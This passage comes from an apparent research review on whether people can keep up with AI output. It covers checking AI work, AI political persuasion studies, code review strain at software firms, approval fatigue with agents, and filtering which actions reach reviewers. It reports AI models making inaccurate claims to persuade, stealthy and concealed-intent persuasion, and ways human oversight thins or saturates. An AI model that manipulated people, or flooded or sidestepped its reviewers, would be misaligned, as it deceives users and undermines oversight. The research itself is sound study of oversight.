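| Delay only | 27.6 | 20.3 | 47.9 |

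The commitment group spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than people who had the full chatbot from the start, then checked the passages almost five minutes faster. They reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) but not significantly more frustration.

Their judgements were no more accurate. Each group judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly, and overall people missed about half of the flaws. When people in the commitment group noticed a flaw, they identified its type 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the group with the full chatbot. But the share of all flaws that people both noticed and identified correctly didn't differ significantly between these two groups (44% and 38%).

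Su and colleagues suggest that early thinking prepared people to check the passages later. The group without AI casts some doubt on this, because its members did all of their own thinking and writing yet took 21 minutes to check the passages. The commitment group may have gained from working longer on the essay or from its conversations with the chatbot, which were more extensive than any other group's.

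It is also uncertain whether commitment did more than a delay would have. The commitment group checked the passages about three minutes faster than the delay group, but Su and colleagues recruited the delay group separately. More than a third of the delay group submitted their essays before they received the writing feature, some because of a faulty timer.

A more targeted method is to ask people specific questions about the machine's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a deliberate error. People rated how ready the work was before and after answering questions about the plan. A control group answered no extra questions.

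Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't add to people's mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, but people rated them as more helpful, so a company that chose between these designs by surveying its users would probably pick the less effective one. Asking both kinds seemed to be no better and possibly worse.

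Forcing functions can also fail in serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing functions didn't reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. It also reports that no known study has tested cognitive forcing against manipulative design in longer conversations with AI systems.

Researchers had planted most of the errors in these experiments. Buçinca's simulated AI system, for example, overlooked an ingredient in a picture, but it didn't search through many explanations for the one most likely to change a person's mind. People who commit to a view before seeing such an explanation might resist it better, but no experiment seems to have tested this.

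## Whether more machine effort makes AI more persuasive to the public

Reviewers are supposed to look for mistakes, even when they have little time, but someone chatting with an AI system about immigration or hospital funding has no such duty and will rarely open a source. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US political campaigns are already experimenting with AI systems that text with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

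Unlike the experiments on reviewers, these experiments measure changes in opinion, because political opinions have no answer key. Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation, and check the accuracy of the arguments separately. A change of opinion isn't a mistake in itself. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. However, the time people have limits how many reasons they can inspect.

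### Claims per minute

Suppose a chatbot writes that a health scheme cost £2 billion, cut waiting times by 12% and had the support of most nurses. That sentence takes a few seconds to read, but checking its three claims would take nine minutes at three minutes each.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, or two to three claims a minute. If we assume each claim takes three minutes to check, checking them all would take 111 minutes, about eight times as long as the conversation.

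The listener also has to read the AI systems' replies. These averaged 294 words each over an average of 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words in total, which take eight minutes to read at the average speed for non-fiction. Someone who spent the other six minutes checking claims, and none writing replies, could check two. If seven of the 37 claims were wrong, checking two at random would have a 35% chance of finding a wrong one.

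In experiments on questions about physics, logic and probability, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who enjoy effortful thinking less were easier to persuade. One explanation it offers is that they were less willing to make the effort needed to answer fluent, information-dense arguments.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest set of experiments on this question. UK adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

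The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person. They also had an AI system extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and check them against the web. Its accuracy ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The table shows how each change affected the shift in people's opinions and the share of accurate claims.

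| Change | Opinion shift (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times more training compute | +1.6 | higher in larger open models |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing the most persuasive draft, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
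| Information about the person | +0.4 | – |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.6 points, so a model would need 100 times the compute of the 2025 frontier models to gain about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by more than that because they had different post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, size had no reliable effect. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also found no significant difference between the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, although it had only three to five results for each.

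The most successful instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. It worked better than instructions to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or simply be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which they call information density, accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested.

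The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation for the most persuasive combinations and about one for the average.

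The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones that support its case.

### Slowing the machine down

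In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the volume of information to test whether it matters. They compared AI systems with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking with a person or a machine. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and bonuses for doing well, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more.

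The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems answered in under a second with more than five times as many words. In a second experiment, the AI systems had to write about 55 words per reply and wait around 92 seconds before sending it. They made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and shifted opinion by 4.2 points less. This made them as persuasive as debaters who had spent about eight hours practising with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.

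This is the best evidence that a machine's speed and volume affect people's opinions, because the researchers assigned the limits at random. But they limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't show whether shorter messages alone would be enough. It also measured persuasion, not how well people judged the claims. Checking twelve claims at three minutes each would still take 36 minutes, and people might have been just as bad at spotting the false ones.

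The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness either. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. They were still as persuasive as the slowed AI systems, which made 12. The debaters seem to have persuaded in other ways too, or made better use of the claims they had.

Participants were poor at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may also have given people less chance to think of counterarguments.

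Other experiments support the finding that current models are persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

### A debate against the clock

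An AI system can also be persuasive with very little text. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate a social or political question with another person or GPT-4. Each debate had four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttals and three for conclusions. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage, so its human opponents usually wrote more.

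In some debates, the opponent also received basic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who didn't have it. Without the information, GPT-4 wasn't significantly more persuasive than a human.

The paper originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result after finding a calculation error (the corrected p-value is 0.07). Personalised GPT-4 was still more persuasive than people, but the experiment no longer shows that personalisation was the cause. The much larger experiments of 2025 found only a small benefit from personalisation.

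The time limits constrained the human debaters but hardly affected GPT-4, which can write two sentences in seconds. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made people less creative and persuasive, especially those who had to read an opponent's personal details and work them into an argument. The experiment therefore compares GPT-4 with hurried amateurs. The debaters in Hackenburg's experiments could prepare for weeks, but they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them too.

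### More drafts and more reasoning

The experiments from 2025 include the closest test of whether extra drafts make an AI system more persuasive to the public. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system used best-of-n sampling, writing at least 12 replies, or 20 in a later experiment, and sending the one with the highest predicted effect. The participants were members of the public, and nobody argued the other side.

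With two open Llama models, the extra drafts raised the average opinion shift by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. The drafts made a small 8-billion-parameter model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With models that companies had already post-trained, the average gain was only 0.6 points from a baseline of 9.8, and there was no gain in one of the two experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies' models wrote more consistent replies, so the reward model had less to choose between. This fits the earlier selection model, in which choosing among drafts helps only as much as the drafts differ. They also note that all the drafts for a reply followed the same persuasion strategy. Drafts with different strategies would vary more, so a campaign that used several strategies for each reply could probably gain more from choosing among the drafts.

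The experiments compared one draft with 12 or 20, so they don't show how persuasiveness rises with the number of drafts. If the selection model holds, going from 12 drafts to 1,000 would roughly double the gain for the open models, from 2.3 points to 4.6, because the expected maximum rises from 1.63 standard deviations above the mean to 3.24. People might become harder to persuade well before 1,000 drafts.

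The chosen drafts also contained more information (about 1.15 more claims per conversation in the open models), so part of the gain may have come from giving people more to read. An experiment could test this by varying the number of drafts while holding the length and number of claims constant.

No published experiment appears to have varied how long a model reasons before it answers and measured the effect on people's attitudes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3, which reasons before answering, on human targets, but compared it with human persuaders rather than with the same model using less reasoning. In Hackenburg's 2026 experiments, the AI systems started replying in under a second, which left almost no time for hidden reasoning, so their persuasive advantage apparently didn't depend on long deliberation.

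*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how persuasive AI models were with reasoning switched on and off, but the audience was other AI models. On questions with known answers, hidden reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.7 points less persuasive and a small Hunyuan model 1.7 points more persuasive. Showing the reasoning to the other model raised persuasion from 46.3% to 65.8%. Meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion to 70.9%. People would presumably notice padding, so these results are weak evidence about voters. But an experiment on reasoning effort does have to control for what the audience sees.

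### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. Instructing a model to provide information about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective strategy tested for getting people to act, for instance by signing a petition.

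A different kind of information can work better. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person relative to a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The difference is large, but the sums were small and came from money people had only just received.

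*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar effect in shopping. After a chatbot tried to persuade them, 61% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 22% when sponsored books merely appeared in search results. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share only to 56%. Persuasion was less effective when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, with 41% choosing a sponsored book.

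### Effects that fade, and people who don't listen

Most of the opinion change fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg's team contacted participants from the later experiments five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation effect had also disappeared.

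The effects of the AI systems' arguments did not fade faster than those of slower human arguments, as one might expect if people had accepted them only because they had no time to think. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people with speed. The kind of argument may also matter, since *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that only narrative arguments still had an effect after seven weeks. A campaign could avoid much of this fading by holding its conversations just before people vote.

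The laboratory results also depend on people who agreed to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 participants. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, some of whom also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

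Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. People who seldom brought up the policy would have seen few arguments, so the small effect may reflect low exposure more than resistance. But low exposure is also normal outside experiments. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

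Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to these models, yet there is no evidence of large effects on real opinion. This is a reasonable objection to the more alarming forecasts, though modest effects would be hard to detect in an election with many other influences. Kalla's experiment is stronger evidence because it had a control group.

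### Persuasion towards the truth

Information-dense persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and the effects lasted two months. They also cite later work by Costello's group showing that language models can persuade people to believe such theories. The method evidently works in both directions, depending on the model's instructions.

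In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford sees the research as good news for human rationality because people respond to evidence and argument. The success of fact-filled conversations partly supports this. But responding to evidence leads people towards the truth only if the evidence is accurate or they can tell when it isn't, and participants in the 2026 experiments mostly couldn't tell.

Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. Training the open models on successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making them less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus view of economists and not to fabricate evidence. It was less persuasive when people believed it was politically biased. This suggests that people discount what a machine tells them,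 possibly because they distrust its politics, even when its facts are correct.

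## Whether reviewers keep up when output rises at work

In experiments on reading time, researchers decide how many questions each judge gets, but at work the number of items to review depends on how much colleagues and their AI systems produce. A reviewer who suddenly receives twice as many has to let some wait, spend less time on each, skip some, or take hours from other work.

### A reviewer's day

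Suppose a programmer sets aside two hours a day to review colleagues' code and spends 20 minutes on each pull request. The programmer can review six a day, and five arrive. The team then adopts AI agents, and eight arrive. If the programmer still spends 20 minutes on each, the backlog grows by two a day. Without a submission cap, the programmer can keep up only by spending 15 minutes on each pull request or by reviewing for 2 hours and 40 minutes a day.

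Suppose one pull request in ten contains a fault, and every ten minutes of review halves the chance of missing it. A reviewer who cuts review time from 20 minutes to 15 misses 35% of faults instead of 25%. The share of pull requests that go through with an unnoticed fault rises from 2.5% to 3.5%, which a team could easily overlook. Because there are also more pull requests, the number of unnoticed faults in 20 working days rises from 2.5 to 5.7.

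Review also limits how much a team gains from writing code faster. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code makes up 25% to 35% of software development. If that share is 30% and AI makes that part twice as fast, a team of the same size can finish at most 18% more work. Even if writing and testing took no time, the team could finish only 43% more, and less if the new code takes longer to review.

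### Longer waits at 655 firms

The best evidence on which of these things happens comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The records combine code changes, tasks in the project-tracking program Jira, calendar events and AI tool use. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

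Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton compared how each firm's work changed after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that adopted the tools later or not at all. This comparison isolates the effect of AI only if the firms would have developed in similar ways without it. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because the date of adoption depends partly on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take. But a firm that expected to grow might have hurried these steps.

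Woodruff gives these changes after firms adopted AI coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Finished Jira tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

Finished work grew a little more than a third as much as pull requests. In the August version of the paper, with data up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in finished tasks and ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Agents may have improved in the five extra months, though the set of firms also changed.

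Reviewers at these firms don't seem to have become less careful. Time spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%, while time spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Review time grew almost exactly as much as the amount of code, which suggests that the average line got about as much attention as before, although the comparison is rough because the two figures are separate estimates. The wait for a reviewer grew by 59.9%, and the time from the start of a review to approval grew by about as much. Work per pull request rose by only about 6%, so most of the added time between start and approval was probably spent waiting for replies and revisions.

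Hiring more reviewers may not shorten the wait quickly. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and new employees need time to learn it. Most of the firms (79.1%) had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that executives will see the larger figure and loosen the rules for automatic approval. That would shorten approval times just as better reviewing would, and the company might not find out for months which had happened.

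Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also found that human work limits the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula, if both have equal weight at the start, doubling AI effort alone raises output by 21%, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26%. Across four app marketplaces, they found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total app use.

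### A company that set out to double its output

Averages across hundreds of firms can hide places where review did become thinner. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such place, a mid-sized software company with 802 developers in the data. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited use of commercial AI coding tools and nearly reached the goal in April 2026.

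By then, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, assuming both describe the same two periods.

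| Human review | Per 100 pull requests at the start | Per 310 later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |

People commented on more changes in total, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have given some of those approvals after reading carefully and finding nothing to criticise, but they would probably have found more to comment on if they had examined the extra changes as closely as before.

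AI review filled much of the gap, rising from 19% of pull requests to 84%. Near the end of the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, which shortened the delay for many of them. Changes that still needed a person's comments never moved as quickly as before. After the goal was announced, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from first human review to merge, even when He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

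The goal may explain why this company differs from the average firm in Jellyfish's records. It counted merged pull requests, so reviewers could help colleagues reach it by approving quickly instead of raising many objections. One company's data isn't enough to establish that the goal was the cause, and this company's generous AI budget also made it unusual.

### Whether quality held

Thinner review had surprisingly little visible effect at this company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

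The number of reversals still grew, although a smaller share of changes were reversals. At the level of AI use the company had reached in April 2026, each developer produced an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reversals. A fault also leads to a reversal only if somebody notices it, and a change that makes the code harder to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

Bug reports did not change significantly at the 655 firms. This is further evidence that quality held, and probably the strongest, because the comparison includes firms that had not adopted the tools. But the paper has no data on outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-written changes had caused outages at their company, which now requires a senior engineer to approve such code.

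Other evidence is less reassuring. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the developers' productivity. These increases could have causes other than AI, but the data include incidents, which could have risen even if the number of bug reports stayed the same.

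### What reviewers say

Such records can't show how closely a reviewer read a change before approving it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company where AI tools are widely available, and surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. They had chosen most of the interviewees for their heavy review loads. The median survey respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. According to DX's *what are code reviews even for*, developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on reviews, which is less than three hours of a 40-hour week.

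Respondents who had worked as developers before AI tools arrived compared their experiences then and now:

| Experience | More than before | Less than before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that are too large | 60% | 13% |
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Authors who can't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
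| Descriptions that lack needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions improved, perhaps because AI systems write them readily, but most of the rest got worse. Of the respondents, 56% also said review drained them more than before, and 24% disagreed. About 9% of recipients answered the survey, and their workloads may differ from those of people who did not.

The interviews suggest that each review has become harder partly because reviewers often can't tell how much of a change their colleague has read. They used to go through a trusted colleague's work quickly, but one developer said that every change now needs the scrutiny an intern's code would get. Another said of rushed authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review." The extra scrutiny makes each review take longer while the number of changes to review is growing.

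Some of the change is welcome. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards larger questions, such as a program's design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. AI tools can deal with many minor faults before a person looks at the code.

Most respondents (82%) had used AI for their own reviews. Of those asked about its effects, 78% said it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up. They tested four measures, covering how much developers used AI for review and how often they saw AI-written comments. People who had used it were slightly more likely to struggle.

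Newman and colleagues suspect that people turn to AI review because they are overloaded. If so, the survey can't show whether the tools help, since users might be even further behind without them. The tools also create some work. Among respondents who had seen AI-written comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. A company could learn more by giving a new review tool to a random half of its teams and comparing their backlogs with those of the other half.

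Developers rated two kinds of strategy as most helpful. One was for the organisation to support review, for example by writing down unstated rules about the code so that AI tools can follow them. The other was to check changes earlier, for example by requiring authors to work through an AI review before they submit a change to a colleague. Interviewees also wanted to save human attention for the most important questions. The survey recorded opinions about what helped and didn't measure whether the strategies caught more faults.

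Few companies seem to have settled rules for reviewing AI-written code. In the survey Kerner reports, only 14% of the 377 respondents said their organisation had clear standards for this and applied them consistently. Nearly half (47%) said their organisation relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who use AI agents may also have to approve individual steps while the agent works, such as running a command or deleting a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how repeated requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also have their own task to think about, and the agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than they can read them.

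Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer." People who hand more work to a machine get less practice at it themselves, so they become less able to notice when the machine goes wrong. The psychologist Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. Careless approvals could also feed into the training of later models. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research, but the evidence on AI agents in particular is still preliminary.

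Running several agents at once adds to the reviewer's load. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that more than 10% of people who use OpenAI's Codex manage three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. If each of three agents asked for approval every five minutes, the person would get a request every 100 seconds on average. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, write that one failure multi-agent systems can produce is oversight becoming saturated before people can intervene.

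Anthropic's study found that many experienced Claude Code users have stopped approving each step. This avoids approval fatigue, but users then have to notice problems without being prompted to look.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review code written by an AI agent. They gave 36 participants Python programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, or had a fault that the checks missed. The researchers recorded where people looked, what they clicked and typed, and signals such as heart rate.

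Participants readily found faults that made a check fail but often missed those that didn't, while feeling very confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of the fault but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several said they realised they weren't paying attention only after something went visibly wrong. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it had proved reliable. Someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to be looking closely when a rare fault appears.

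### How to tell when review has become a formality

A very short review is a warning sign. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines. If each line has about ten words, reading all 66 takes nearly three minutes at the average reading speed for non-fiction. A person who approves a pull request of that size 20 seconds after opening it has probably not read it.

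A long review proves much less. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that someone may be reading carefully while barely clicking, or may be busy only with routine motions. Review times in company records often include hours when nobody was looking at the change. At He's company, time to approval could rise while the number of human comments fell, so a manager who watched only the delay would have concluded that reviewers were being more careful.

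Trends within one person's work are more useful. A reviewer whose approvals double while comments stay at three a month may have run out of attention, even if no single approval looks suspicious. A more direct test is to include a few changes with known faults, block them from being merged, and count how many the reviewers catch. The silent faults in the experiment served the same purpose. This test avoids having to infer the quality of a review from the time it took.

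### When showing a person less catches more

To reduce the risk of a bad action, a company might ask a person to approve everything. Whether this is the safest choice depends on how quickly the person tires. Computer scientists study a related problem called learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person.

Suppose an AI system wants to take 200 actions in a day, ten of them harmful. A fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, but each request they review that day lowers this chance by 1% of its current value. A filter can rank the requests by risk and show the reviewer only the riskiest. The numbers in this table are invented.

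| Requests shown | Harmful ones among them | Average share caught | Harmful ones caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 10 | 39% | 3.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 57% | 5.1 |
| 50 | 8 | 71% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 82% | 4.9 |

The reviewer stops the most harm when shown only a quarter of the 200 requests, even though the filter misses two harmful actions. With 20 requests, the reviewer is more alert, but the filter misses too many harmful actions. If the reviewer could keep catching 90% of harmful actions all day, showing all 200 requests would be best, and the reviewer would catch nine of the ten. Whether to send people fewer requests therefore depends on how fast their attention fades, which a company would have to measure in its own staff.

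Limits on each person's time also affect who should review what. Suppose ten difficult and ten routine changes arrive in random order, each with one fault, and two reviewers can each check ten a day. Both find every fault in routine changes, but in difficult ones the senior reviewer misses 10% and the junior one misses 40%. A system that sends each new change to the better available reviewer gives the senior reviewer the first ten, about half of them routine, and an average of 2.5 faults are missed. If the senior reviewer gets all ten difficult changes instead, the average falls to one. To assign them this way, the system has to take the whole day's work into account before assigning any of it.

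Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach for its own code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team runs automated checks and AI reviews, and uses a change's risk to decide whether a person must approve it. The team aims to spend less time on manual review without causing more production incidents or breaking existing features. To find out what this process misses, the team could have people closely review a random sample of the changes that no person had to approve.
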